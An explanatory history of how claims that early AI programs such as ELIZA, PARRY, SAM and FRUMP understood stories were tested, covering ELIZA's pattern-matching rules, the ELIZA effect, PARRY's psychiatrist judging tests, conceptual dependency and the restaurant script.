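# How claims that AI programs understood stories were tested, from ELIZA to language models

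## What it means to say that a program understands a story

A story-understanding program takes in a short narrative or news report and answers questions about it, retells it or summarises it. Artificial intelligence researchers built a number of these programs in the 1970s. The best known came from Yale University, where Roger Schank's group produced SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which handled stories about restaurant visits and other routine events, and FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), which skimmed a live news wire. An older program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, only carried on a typed conversation, yet some of its users believed that it understood them. Builders or onlookers credited all of these programs with understanding, and critics disagreed. Researchers have been devising tests to settle such disputes ever since, most recently for large language models.

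The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, illustrated the work of Schank's group with two stories about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. In the first, the hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and the man storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Nearly everyone who is asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no. In the second, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before he pays, so the answer is yes. No sentence in either story is about eating, so the reader has to infer both answers.

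Questions like this one were stronger tests because a program could not answer them simply by copying words from the story. It can answer "What did the man order?" by copying the word that follows "ordered". To answer the question about eating, it needs knowledge that the story doesn't state, such as that customers rarely eat food that has made them angry. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, held that readers of any story always have to make inferences to connect one sentence with the next. He expected a program's finished record of a restaurant story to include events the story didn't mention, such as the customer sitting down. At MIT, Charniak (1972) had already posed a subtler problem of the same kind in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*. Janet wants Jack's paints, looks at the picture he is painting, and tells him that the paints make it look funny. The question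 is why she said that.

SAM could answer some questions whose answers a story did not state. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* printed a session about a customer, John, who orders lobster, gets it quickly and leaves a large tip. To "What did John eat?" SAM replied "Lobster", and to "Did John enjoy the lobster?" it replied "Probably". A set of lecture slides, *Understanding Connected Text*, reproduces another session, about a burnt hamburger. Asked why John didn't eat the hamburger, SAM answered that it was overdone. This is weaker evidence of understanding than another answer from the same session, because the question reveals that John didn't eat. The story mentions neither anger nor payment, but when asked whether John paid the check, SAM answered that he did not, because he was angry about the hamburger and left.

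### Three claims

"This program understands stories" can mean several things, and people on opposite sides of the dispute were not always arguing about the same one. The *performance claim* is that the program gives good answers to questions about new stories. The *process claim* is that it gets those answers in the way its builders describe. For SAM, that meant matching the story against a script, a stored sequence of the usual events in a familiar situation. The *understanding claim* is that the program understands the story in the same sense that a person does.

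Any of these claims can be false while another is true. A program whose only rule is to answer "no" to any question about eating if the story contains the word "burned", and "yes" otherwise, would get both of Searle's stories right. If its builder says that it reasons about customers and their motives, the process claim is false, however many questions the program answers correctly. Conversely, a program may apply a script exactly as its builder says and still be useless on nine stories out of ten.

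The performance claim can be tested by giving the program stories, counting the right answers and comparing the count with what people or simpler programs achieve. The value of the test depends on who picks the stories. A run on examples that the builders chose or wrote themselves is a demonstration, which shows that the program can work but not that it usually does. Gerald DeJong, one of Schank's own students, complained in *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), his dissertation on FRUMP, that the typical language program could correctly process few inputs beyond the examples it was built for. Some worked on only one or two sentences. Their builders would then state or imply that a real working system only required adding vocabulary and perhaps some knowledge of the world. According to DeJong, nobody had ever extended one of these systems far enough to make it practical.

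Right answers are weak evidence for the process claim, because many processes can lead to the same answer. Inspecting the program is more useful, and anyone with access to SAM's code could check whether it used a script. But the Yale group was also interested in people, which led to a more ambitious version of the process claim that Searle set out separately. It held that what the program does explains how human beings understand stories, so evidence for it has to come from human beings. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, recalled that he had wanted his early representations of meaning to be as psychologically correct as possible, but that he had no training in experiments and "had only my intuitions to rely on" for psychological evidence. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) later ran experiments on how people organise their knowledge of stereotyped activities, starting from the observation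 that readers of a brief restaurant text can say whether John ate and whether he received a bill. Such results could support scripts as a theory of human memory, but they would not show how well any program reads.

The evidence needed to show that a program understands stories depends on how understanding is defined. If understanding is an ability, then a program that performs well enough on a wide enough range of stories has it. If it requires something further, such as knowing what the word "hamburger" refers to, then even a perfect score might not show that the program understands. Searle took the latter view and argued that no program could understand merely by running. A test can therefore undermine a claim of understanding, by showing that the program doesn't perform as claimed, more easily than it can establish one.

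### Two definitions from the 1970s

Some of the builders said precisely what they meant by understanding. DeJong defined understanding a text as "the creation of an unambiguous, conceptual representation of that text". He added that the representation must contain none of the text's own words and must include the text's events and causal relations, whether stated or implied.

Under this definition, a program has to settle on one meaning for an ambiguous sentence. His example is "He took it", which means one thing after a remark about John's medicine, another after a remark about an exposed bishop in a chess game, and another after a piece of sound advice. The representation also can't rely on the text's own words, so "the man stormed out" and "the man left in a rage" should lead to much the same representation. Finally, it has to include implied events, so for the hamburger story it should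 record that the man did not eat, and why.

On this definition, understanding happens inside the program before it prints anything. DeJong noted that most systems had a question answerer or a summariser attached, but he regarded these as ways to "demonstrate understanding" that did not affect the process itself.

Other researchers judged understanding by a program's outputs. Meyer wrote in *Infants in Children Stories* (1972), an MIT memo: "By understand we mean the ability to answer questions about the story." Lehnert's *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977) calls question answering "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension", which is not quite a definition. SAM's builders added the tasks of paraphrase and summary. Together, these give a behavioural definition, under which a program understands a story if it answers questions about it, paraphrases it and summarises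 it as people do.

A program can meet one definition and fail the other. The one-rule program that looks for "burned" builds no representation, so it fails DeJong's test, but it passes the behavioural one as long as it is asked only the question its rule answers. A program with an excellent representation but a clumsy sentence generator would pass DeJong's test and fail the behavioural one. An outsider can apply the behavioural definition without learning the builders' notation, but the result depends on which questions the outsider asks.

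DeJong's definition has a similar gap. A story implies countless facts, such as that the restaurant had a door and the man had a mouth, and the definition doesn't specify which of them the representation must include. The AI company Elemental Cognition took up this problem many years later in *Our New Position Paper*. It proposed that test designers first establish what content a machine needs to grasp for a given purpose, including content that a passage only implies or relies on, and then write their questions. Read strictly, DeJong's definition would not be satisfied by his own program, FRUMP, because he designed it to extract only the most important facts from an article. He seems to have been aware of this, and often put "understand" in quotation marks when he wrote about FRUMP.

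Both definitions describe something that a program could achieve by following rules, and Searle disputed that this amounts to what people do when they read. The claim that a program meets either definition is therefore weaker than the claim that it understands a story, but it gave researchers something they could check.

### The tools of testing

Most of the checks researchers have used since then are based on a few ideas, and the hamburger example can illustrate nearly all of them.

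*Unseen text* is test material that the program had not processed and its builders had not read before the test, such as a restaurant story from tomorrow's newspaper rather than one the programmer wrote while debugging the restaurant script. DeJong emphasized the use of unseen text with FRUMP, which took its input directly from the United Press International wire.

*Coverage* is the share of incoming texts that a program can handle at all. A program that has only a restaurant script cannot handle a story about a burglary.

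A *baseline* is the score of a simple method, or of people, on the same test. Suppose the man eats his hamburger in nine out of ten test stories. A program that always answers "yes" when asked whether he ate it will score 90% without using the story, so a story-understanding program that scores 85% is below this baseline. Searle's pair of stories is better designed in this respect because the same question has opposite answers, so always answering "yes" scores only 50%.

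In a *partial-input test*, the examiner withholds part of each item to see whether the program can answer without it. For example, the examiner might ask "Did the man eat the hamburger?" without supplying the story. If the program's score barely drops, its correct answers came from the wording of the questions or from general expectations about hamburgers, so the test was not measuring reading.

An *altered-item test* changes an item slightly, in a way that should give no trouble to a reader who followed the story. For example, the story of the happy customer could also mention that the cook had burned his hand that morning. People will still say that the man ate his hamburger, but the one-rule program will now answer that he didn't. Lehnert, one of SAM's builders, gave a harder variation in which the waiter drops the hamburger on the floor on his way from the kitchen, and John eats it and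 leaves. Asked why John ate it, a person would guess that he didn't know it had been dropped. Lehnert classed this among the questions that scripts could not answer, and she described the general problem of recognising and explaining unusual events as far from resolved. A later test showing that SAM failed on the dropped hamburger would therefore have confirmed a limitation she had already published.

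*Error analysis* means sorting wrong answers by cause. The lecture slides that reproduce SAM's hamburger session also include a famous mistake by FRUMP, which was given a headline saying that the Pope's death had shaken the Western Hemisphere and produced a summary that included an earthquake. An error like this can reveal more about how a program works than a page of correct summaries, because it shows what the program was responding to. DeJong's dissertation includes a table of the causes of FRUMP's errors, which is more than demonstrations usually offered.

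### A worked example of coverage

Of all these ideas coverage is the easiest to overlook, because a program's builders can leave it out and still report a true number. Suppose that 1,000 stories arrive, each with one question. A program has scripts that fit 100 of them, and it answers 75 of those 100 questions correctly. Its builders report a score of 75%. The share of all the questions that it answered correctly is

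0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075,

or 7.5%. Both figures are accurate. The higher one describes how well the scripts work where they apply, and the lower one describes what a person who needed all 1,000 answers would get.

The result is even smaller when compared with a baseline. If "yes" is the right answer for 60 of the 100 covered stories, the scripts add 15 correct answers per thousand stories over a program without scripts.

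The example has so far assumed that the program answers questions only about stories within its range, but it may also answer some outside it. Schank pointed out that a sentence about fuel oil being delivered to a restaurant should not call up the restaurant script, even though it contains the word "restaurant". If the program makes this kind of mistake on 50 of the 900 stories outside its range, and answers all 50 wrongly, it will have given 150 answers, 75 of them right. Its score on the questions it answered will have fallen to 50%.

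Builders can also raise the reported score by making the program less useful. If they remove every script except the most reliable one, which fits 20 stories, and the program gets 19 of those right, the score rises from 75% to 95% while the number of correct answers falls from 75 to 19.

Extending the program to more stories is hard. To answer half of the 1,000 questions correctly at the original 75%, it would have to cover 667 stories, more than six times as many as before. Each extra script would probably cover fewer stories, since builders tend to start with common situations. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson, who invented scripts, conceded in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, that they could not begin to put in every script that every possible story would need. For situations that no script fits, they turned to more general knowledge about how people plan.

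## ELIZA, PARRY and the people who believed them, 1966–1976

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966, for one of the first computers that many people could use at once from separate typewriters. A user typed a remark and pressed the carriage return twice, and ELIZA typed a reply, whatever the remark was.

ELIZA combined a general program for matching and rearranging text with a separate file of keywords and rules that determined its replies. Weizenbaum called this file a script, years before Schank and Abelson gave the word a different meaning. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who drew patients out by reflecting their remarks back to them. There were also scripts in Welsh and German.

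### How ELIZA produced a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method in enough detail for other programmers to copy it. He also printed the DOCTOR script, so a reader can work out the replies by hand.

The program read a remark from left to right and looked up each word in the script's list of keywords. The highest-ranking keyword it found determined the reply. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me", where both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If "I" had ranked higher, ELIZA would have typed something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and the reply is a question about who that person is.

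During the same pass, the program swapped pronouns, so that "my" became "your" and "me" became "you". It also cut the remark down to a single phrase. When it reached a comma or full stop, it discarded the rest of the remark if it had already found a keyword, and otherwise discarded what it had read so far.

Each keyword came with a list of patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules, and the program tried them in order. A zero in a pattern stood for any number of words, so (0 YOUR 0) matched any text that contained "your" and divided it into the words before "your", the word itself and the words after it. Each pattern had its own reassembly rules, templates for the reply with numbers marking where the pieces went.

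The best-known ELIZA conversation, which Weizenbaum printed in the paper, begins with a user typing that men are all alike. Her third remark is "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." "Well" is not a keyword, so the program drops it when it reaches the comma. It then finds the keyword "my" and swaps the pronouns to get "your boyfriend made you come here". The first pattern under "my" requires a word that the script tags as family. "Mother" and "father" have the tag but "boyfriend" does not, so the pattern fails. The next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), matches any sentence containing "your". Here its third piece is "boyfriend made you come here". The pattern's first template, (YOUR 3), puts "your" before that piece, and ELIZA types "Your boyfriend made you come here".

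If a later remark fitted the same pattern, the program used the next template on the list, "Why do you say your", followed by the third piece. It used every template before repeating one.

ELIZA also saved the boyfriend remark for later. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, the program also ran the text through one of four special templates, chosen at random, and stored the result. Much later in the conversation, the user typed only "Bullies." This contained no keyword, so ELIZA took the oldest stored sentence and printed a question about whether that had anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same reply at that point, although the reply reads like a therapist connecting the men who bully her with the man who sent her.

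When ELIZA found no keyword and did not use a stored sentence, it gave stock replies such as "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully".

This procedure doesn't depend on what the user's words mean. Weizenbaum himself pointed out that a rule can turn "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH" whatever BLAH is. Under the rules he printed, if a user types "I am the capital of France", ELIZA will first reply "Is it because you are the capital of France that you came to me". This input is an altered item, like those in the tests described earlier, and ELIZA fails it.

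### What the recovered code corrects

For decades hardly anyone saw ELIZA's original code. Weizenbaum had published the method and the DOCTOR script but not the program itself, and other people wrote the versions that spread. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a copy in the language Lisp, and it spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a short version in BASIC for owners of home computers.

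In 2021, Jeff Shrager, who had written that BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original in a box of Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. Lane, Hay and colleagues transcribed the code by hand, wrote replacements for a few missing functions and got it running in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer Weizenbaum had used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

The code shows that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, a combination of a general programming language and his own tools for handling lists. Many people believe he wrote it in Lisp. Most researchers knew ELIZA through Cosell's Lisp copy, and the printed DOCTOR script looks like Lisp because MAD-SLIP and Lisp both write lists in nested brackets.

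The 1966 paper also mentions that a "teacher" could improve ELIZA's language. In the recovered program, a user typed a plus sign, ELIZA answered "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME", and the user then added or rewrote rules by hand. ELIZA didn't learn new rules from its conversations, though a modern reader may take "teacher" to mean machine learning.

ELIZA existed in several versions, and the recovered one differs slightly from the one described in the paper. For instance, it lacks the rule that lets the program give up on one keyword and try the next. It also has a bug that nobody had noticed by reading the code, which makes it crash if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

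The archive contains other conversations that Weizenbaum had edited by hand, so the famous one was worth checking, and the restoration made that possible. Lane and colleagues loaded the printed script, corrected for misprints, and typed in the user's side. The program gave almost all of the published replies. It could not handle "I'm depressed", which the team changed to "I am depressed", and it answered "You are like my father in some ways" with a fragment of its own rules. Both failures occurred because this version lacks certain features.

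The replies are therefore what the rules produce, and Weizenbaum's account of the process holds up. We can't tell from the code whether a real patient, or any real user, typed the other side, or how many duller conversations he passed over before choosing this one. The conversation was a demonstration, though Weizenbaum was unusually honest in printing the rules beside it.

### What Weizenbaum claimed

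Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA opens with the saying that to explain is to explain away. He wrote that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". The observer then stops seeing the program as intelligent and treats it as a curiosity. Weizenbaum published ELIZA's mechanism to bring about this change, and wrote that few programs had ever needed it more.

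Weizenbaum had been suspicious of impressive programs for some time. In a 1962 magazine article, *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, partly reprinted in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he described a simple way for a computer to play the board game gomoku. He argued that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that one could measure the programmer's success by taking the percentage of observers fooled and multiplying it by the time they took to catch on.

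Weizenbaum also explained how the therapist's role helped ELIZA seem to understand. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A therapist can therefore appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid, so the programmer doesn't have to store any knowledge. Weizenbaum argued that the patient supplies the purpose, the insight and the background knowledge.

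ELIZA's psychiatrist role also needed the user's cooperation. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, reported that he told new users to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the part. When they did, the replies quickly got worse. A successful conversation under these instructions is therefore weak evidence of how ELIZA would have coped with someone who hadn't been given them.

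Weizenbaum wrote in his 1966 paper *ELIZA* that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can "draw valid conclusions" from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not do this, if only because it discarded nearly everything it read. He said that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He wanted a successor that would reveal its misunderstandings so that people could correct them. If a user said that he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, such a program might infer that he was divorced or widowed, or at least treat that as a possibility.

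Weizenbaum made one exception to the claim that ELIZA held no information about the world. The program answers "Everybody hates me" with a question about whether the user can think of anyone in particular. The rule that produces this answer relies on a hypothesis about what people mean by "everybody", which Weizenbaum had built into it.

A year later Weizenbaum was less cautious. By then he had written a new ELIZA that could do arithmetic and store facts. He published a paper with a session in which a user gives the program formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, then says that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area. The program asks whether to treat the ball as a circle. When the user says no, it asks whether to treat it as a sphere, and then computes the right answer. Weizenbaum wrote that the programs in this session and others in the paper, including a lesson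 on synchronising clocks, had "understood what they were being told".

He claimed that the program understood, but only after redefining "understand". He argued that nobody ever understands another person completely, because that would require sharing a whole life's experience. People settle for understanding that is good enough for some purpose, and he proposed judging machines the same way. By that standard, a program that asks relevant questions and solves problems about finding areas would qualify for that purpose. He acknowledged that the purpose was narrow. The sentence "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" contains five of the program's keywords, but he said the program would reply that it hadn't understood.

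He did not give the same credit to the boyfriend conversation, which he reprinted in the same paper. He told readers that any continuity they perceived there was an illusion, except in the last reply. Every other reply responded only to the remark just before it.

### What ELIZA was for

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a laboratory instrument for studying how people interpret what a machine types. The full title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper, he proposes experiments in which the researcher would gradually make the program worse to find the point where users stopped believing in it. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, of further experiments on misunderstanding. Later writers have often described ELIZA instead as an attempt to build a conversational machine,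 or even to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation.

Weizenbaum's colleague David Parnas, a software engineer, gives a similar account in his column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. He recalls Weizenbaum insisting in talks and conversations that he had never aimed to create intelligence.

Shrager's case is good, but it rests more on what Weizenbaum planned than on what he did. Shrager acknowledges that Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person communication, and they noticed that arguments about whether the computer was intelligent tended to distract from the research. Weizenbaum had asked in 1966 what users come to believe about the machine and why, but this question went largely unanswered, and the evidence that remains is anecdotal.

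### How good is the evidence that people believed in it?

The 1966 paper reports that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. It doesn't say how many subjects there were, what they had been told beforehand, or how anyone tried to convince them.

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described several reactions that had shocked him. Some psychiatrists believed that DOCTOR could become an almost automatic form of psychotherapy. People who used the program became emotionally involved with it. Many people also believed that ELIZA had shown a general solution to the problem of getting computers to understand language.

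The psychiatrists' reaction is the best documented, because one of them wrote about it. In 1966, Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work, published a proposal with two colleagues for computer psychotherapy, suggesting that one system might handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum mentioned Colby's plans the following year and predicted that technical problems would delay them for a very long time. But Colby was claiming that computer psychotherapy could be useful, and a treatment can help people without understanding them, as a workbook of exercises may.

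The main evidence that people became emotionally involved with ELIZA is Weizenbaum's story about his secretary. He told it in 1967, nine years before his 1976 book, which makes it more credible than a late reminiscence. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In a recording broadcast by the American podcast 99% Invisible, he told the story a little differently, saying that he had asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder as she typed.

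In both versions she asks Weizenbaum to leave, but that doesn't establish what she believed. He wrote in 1967 that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". She was typing about herself, or pretending to, while her employer read every word. Anyone in that position might want him to leave, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary. The story comes entirely from Weizenbaum, who didn't name her, and no surviving transcript is known to be hers. Some later writers have identified her as the woman who told ELIZA that her boyfriend had made her come there, though nothing connects the two.

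In a related story in the book, Weizenbaum suggested recording everyone's conversations with ELIZA, and people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Retellings sometimes merge this with the first story, so that an outraged secretary discovers he has been reading her logs. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a popular history, also mentions an unnamed MIT professor who was amazed at how many people didn't understand that they were talking to a computer. If he was right, some users were mistaken in a more basic way than the secretary, but it is hard to conclude more from an unnamed witness.

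The belief in a general solution is the hardest of these reactions to check, because Weizenbaum did not name anyone who held it. His own papers contradict it. In the 1966 paper he wrote that ELIZA's "understanding" could go only so far, however good the script, and in the 1967 paper he wrote that general understanding of language was still out of reach.

Experiments that began before ELIZA existed provide better evidence of how readily people find meaning in replies. In the late 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited people to try what he called a new approach to psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor in another room questions about their serious personal problems, and the counsellor could answer only "yes" or "no". The answers were random, but the participants took them as responses to their questions and often felt that they knew what the counsellor had in mind.

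This is a useful baseline for ELIZA, because if people can feel understood by random answers, their feeling understood by a program is no evidence that the program understands. Garfinkel, who later studied conversations with ELIZA itself, thought his participants were doing what everyone does in conversation, rather than being deluded. They assumed that the other party was making sense and tried to work out what it meant.

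### The "ELIZA effect"

This tendency later became known as the "ELIZA effect", a term Weizenbaum's papers on ELIZA don't use. He wrote of an "illusion of understanding" and, in 1976, of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Programmers used "ELIZA effect" as slang for people's habit of attaching familiar associations to the symbols a computer uses. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the term widely known in a 1995 essay, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, where he defined it as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which someone might take as gratitude.

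Hofstadter was mainly worried about AI research, including work by experts who knew exactly how their programs worked. Popular usage has since become looser. Smithsonian Magazine applies the term to "projecting human qualities onto a machine", which would include giving a car a name.

The ELIZA effect describes what users and onlookers do, so it can occur even when a program's builder has claimed nothing. ELIZA is the clearest case. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper introducing the program said that it concealed its lack of understanding, but people credited it with understanding anyway. It is therefore misleading to call ELIZA, at least the 1966 program, a debunked claim of machine understanding. Publishing the mechanism did not work as Weizenbaum had hoped, because it allowed others to build copies, and far more people typed to the copies than read the explanation.

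### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Colby went on to develop PARRY at Stanford in the early 1970s. The program played the patient, a paranoid man who thinks the Mafia is after him. It matched the user's words against stored patterns, as ELIZA did, but it also kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. These scores rose when the interviewer touched on a sensitive subject, making the replies more evasive or hostile. Colby offered PARRY as a model of how paranoia works. This was a process claim, and a more ambitious claim than Weizenbaum had made for ELIZA.

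Colby also tested PARRY, at a time when few builders of language programs tested theirs. He published the design in 1972 with Franklin Hilf, Sylvia Weber and Helena Kraemer, in *Turing-like Indistinguishability Tests for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient diagnosed with paranoia by teletype, and rated how paranoid each seemed. The psychiatrists did not know that a program was involved.

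The team then sent 100 other psychiatrists pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, and asked which was the computer's. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. The team asked 100 computer scientists the same question, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right.

Both groups did about as well as chance, but with only 41 answers, the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 67%. The judges were also reading conversations that someone else had conducted, so they could not ask questions that might have exposed the program. PARRY's role, like DOCTOR's, also helped hide its failures, because when a paranoid patient ignores a question or answers a different one, a psychiatrist is likely to attribute it to the illness.

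Weizenbaum thought that the test would validate almost anything. In a satirical 1974 letter to the *Communications of the ACM*, he claimed to have a program that simulated an autistic patient by never responding to what anyone typed. No judge could tell its transcript, or that of an unplugged typewriter, from that of a patient who never spoke, so both were successful models of autism by Colby's standard. In his view, matching a patient's outputs did nothing to support Colby's process claim.

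In *Artificial Paranoia* (1975), Colby accepted that a model's builder learns very little from asking judges to pick out the machine. So he had psychiatrists rate the transcripts on a dozen scales, such as suspiciousness, delusions and failure to comprehend language. As a baseline, he added a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a mute program would still match a mute patient on every scale. But it is a much harder test for a program that talks, and PARRY did worse on it. The psychiatrists rated PARRY as significantly more prone than the patients to misunderstand the interviewer.

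## How SAM and its successors read stories, 1969–1983

ELIZA and PARRY worked directly on the words a user typed. Schank wanted a program to first turn each sentence into a record of its meaning, so that "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary got a book from John" would produce the same record. He called his notation for these records *conceptual dependency*. His students built their story programs on it, first at Stanford and, from 1974, at Yale.

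### Conceptual dependency

Schank came to the problem from machine translation. He reasoned that people can translate from one language to another and in a sense think in neither, so the mind must hold meanings in a form that belongs to no language. The version he published in 1969 still looked much like English words joined by arrows, and verbs with several senses were hard to represent. "Have" means different things in "have a soda", "have ten dollars" and "have cancer". Schank could have numbered the senses, but he didn't know how many there would be or what to do when two of them partly overlapped.

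Schank found a solution by considering the sentence "I want money". Someone who says this wants another person to do something that gives the speaker money. Schank could fill in most of that event: the actor was "someone", the object was money and the recipient was "I". The action had no name, so he called it "trans", for "transfer". The same action was also part of the meaning of "give", "take", "buy" and "sell". He and his students looked for other actions of this kind, and by the time of Schank and Abelson's 1977 book they had listed eleven *primitive acts*.

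| Act | What happens | Verbs that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | possession or control passes to someone | give, take, buy |
| PTRANS | something changes its location | go, put |
| MTRANS | information passes between people, or within one mind | tell, remember |
| MBUILD | someone forms a new thought from old ones | decide, conclude |
| PROPEL | someone applies force to a thing | push, throw |
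| MOVE | someone moves a part of the body | kick, kiss |
| GRASP | someone takes hold of a thing | grab, clutch |
| INGEST | someone takes a thing into the body | eat, smoke |
| EXPEL | someone forces a thing out of the body | spit, cry |
| SPEAK | someone makes a sound | say, shout |
| ATTEND | someone directs a sense organ at a thing | look, listen |

Each act has slots, or roles, for the participants. For "John gave Mary a book", a program would fill them like this:

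- Act: ATRANS
- Actor: John
- Object: book
- From: John
- To: Mary

"Mary took a book from John" has the same record except that Mary is the actor. "John sold Mary a book" needs a second ATRANS for the money going from Mary to John. "John gave Mary a kiss" has the same grammar as the original sentence, but nothing changes hands, so the act is a MOVE of John's lips towards Mary. In her memoir, *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, Lehnert recalled that this difference between giving a book and giving a kiss preoccupied her when she arrived at Yale as a student. She could find no body of expertise that explained how people grasp it.

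The acts also let a programmer write one inference rule for many verbs. The rule that the recipient has the object after any ATRANS covers "give", "sell", "lend" and "donate". Schank wrote that an act meant nothing in the system beyond the inferences that might follow from it. Nouns had no such inferences attached. In the record above, "book" is only a label, and a programmer has to add any facts about books separately.

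Schank had hoped to discover how people represent meaning, but he later said he had cared less about whether the list of acts was ultimately correct than whether it was usable, because a large group of students needed a common notation so that their programs could exchange data. The notation's usefulness in programs is therefore not much evidence that people think in eleven acts.

### MARGIE and too many inferences

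Schank had noticed early on that a record of a sentence's meaning often has to include things the sentence leaves out. One of his examples was the reply "I just had an ice cream cone" to an offer of chocolate. To recognise this as a refusal, a program has to work out that someone who receives chocolate can eat it, that eating it would satisfy him, and that the ice cream has already satisfied him.

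In 1972 Schank and three colleagues at Stanford, Charles Rieger, Christopher Riesbeck and Neil Goldman, began designing MARGIE, a program to make such inferences. Each colleague wrote one of its three parts. Riesbeck's analyser turned English into conceptual dependency, Rieger's MEMORY drew inferences, and Goldman's BABEL turned the results back into English.

The analyser used the slots to predict what was coming. "Ate" called up INGEST, which needs something edible as its object, so the program took "hot dog" in "John ate a hot dog" to mean the sausage rather than a dog that was hot. This worked well on single sentences, but MARGIE had great difficulty with more than one. Dyer (1982) explains why in *In-Depth Understanding*, a Yale dissertation. MEMORY drew every inference it could from a sentence, then did the same with each inference, since each was itself a record in conceptual dependency.

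The number of inferences grows quickly. If every record leads to five inferences (an invented figure), one sentence produces 5 in the first round, 25 in the second, 125 in the third and 625 in the fourth, or 780 altogether. A second sentence produces another 780, and the program might have to compare more than 600,000 pairs, nearly all irrelevant, to find out how the two sentences are connected. MARGIE had no good way to tell which inferences mattered to the text.

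### The restaurant script

By the mid-1970s Schank was trying to represent whole paragraphs as chains of causes, in which an act results in a state and that state enables another act. For example, John goes to the shop, so he is at the shop, so he can buy milk there. But some connections are too long to work out this way. Entering a building doesn't imply paying someone there later, yet people who hear that John went into a restaurant are not surprised to hear about the bill.

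Schank argued that people who have been to restaurants remember how the events there fit together, so they don't have to work out the connection each time. A script is a stored chain of such events, which a program can use instead of generating and sifting through hundreds of inferences.

The restaurant script in Schank and Abelson's book has roles for a customer, a waiter, a cook, a cashier and an owner. Its props include tables, a menu, food, a check and money. The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. The results are that the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more.

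Four scenes, written in conceptual dependency, come between the entry conditions and the results. In the entering scene, the customer PTRANSes himself into the restaurant, looks for a table and sits down. In the ordering scene, he reads the menu and MTRANSes his choice to the waiter, who passes it to the cook. In the eating scene, the food goes from the cook to the waiter to the customer, who INGESTs it. In the exiting scene, the waiter brings the check, and the customer tips, pays and leaves.

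A script could also have several versions, called tracks. The slides in *Understanding Connected Text* describe a fast-food track, in which customers seat themselves, pay before they eat and don't tip. SAM's builders left that track out of its early restaurant script.

Scenes in the script had alternative paths. SAM used one as the default when the story didn't indicate which path was taken. Others covered ordinary variations, such as a hostess seating the customer, and a few covered problems, such as a customer who couldn't pay and might have to wash dishes. Someone had to anticipate each kind of problem and write a path for it.

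### SAM reads about a lobster dinner

The lobster story Lehnert published in 1975 shows how the parts worked together. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster. He is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes.

SAM first analysed the sentences with ELI, a descendant of MARGIE's analyser. ELI turned the first sentence into a PTRANS in which John was both the actor and the object, since he moved himself, and the restaurant was the destination.

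SAM then selected a script by comparing the record with patterns that could open one. The restaurant pattern had blanks for the customer and the place, so "John walked into Leone's" would have matched as well. Once SAM had opened the script, it put John in the customer's role. Selecting a script could hardly go wrong in the version that read the lobster story, which had only one.

SAM then matched each later sentence to an event in the script. It matched "The hostess gave John a menu" to the script's ATRANS of a menu to the customer and filled in the hostess as the giver, which the script had left open. When John ordered lobster, SAM filled that in as the food.

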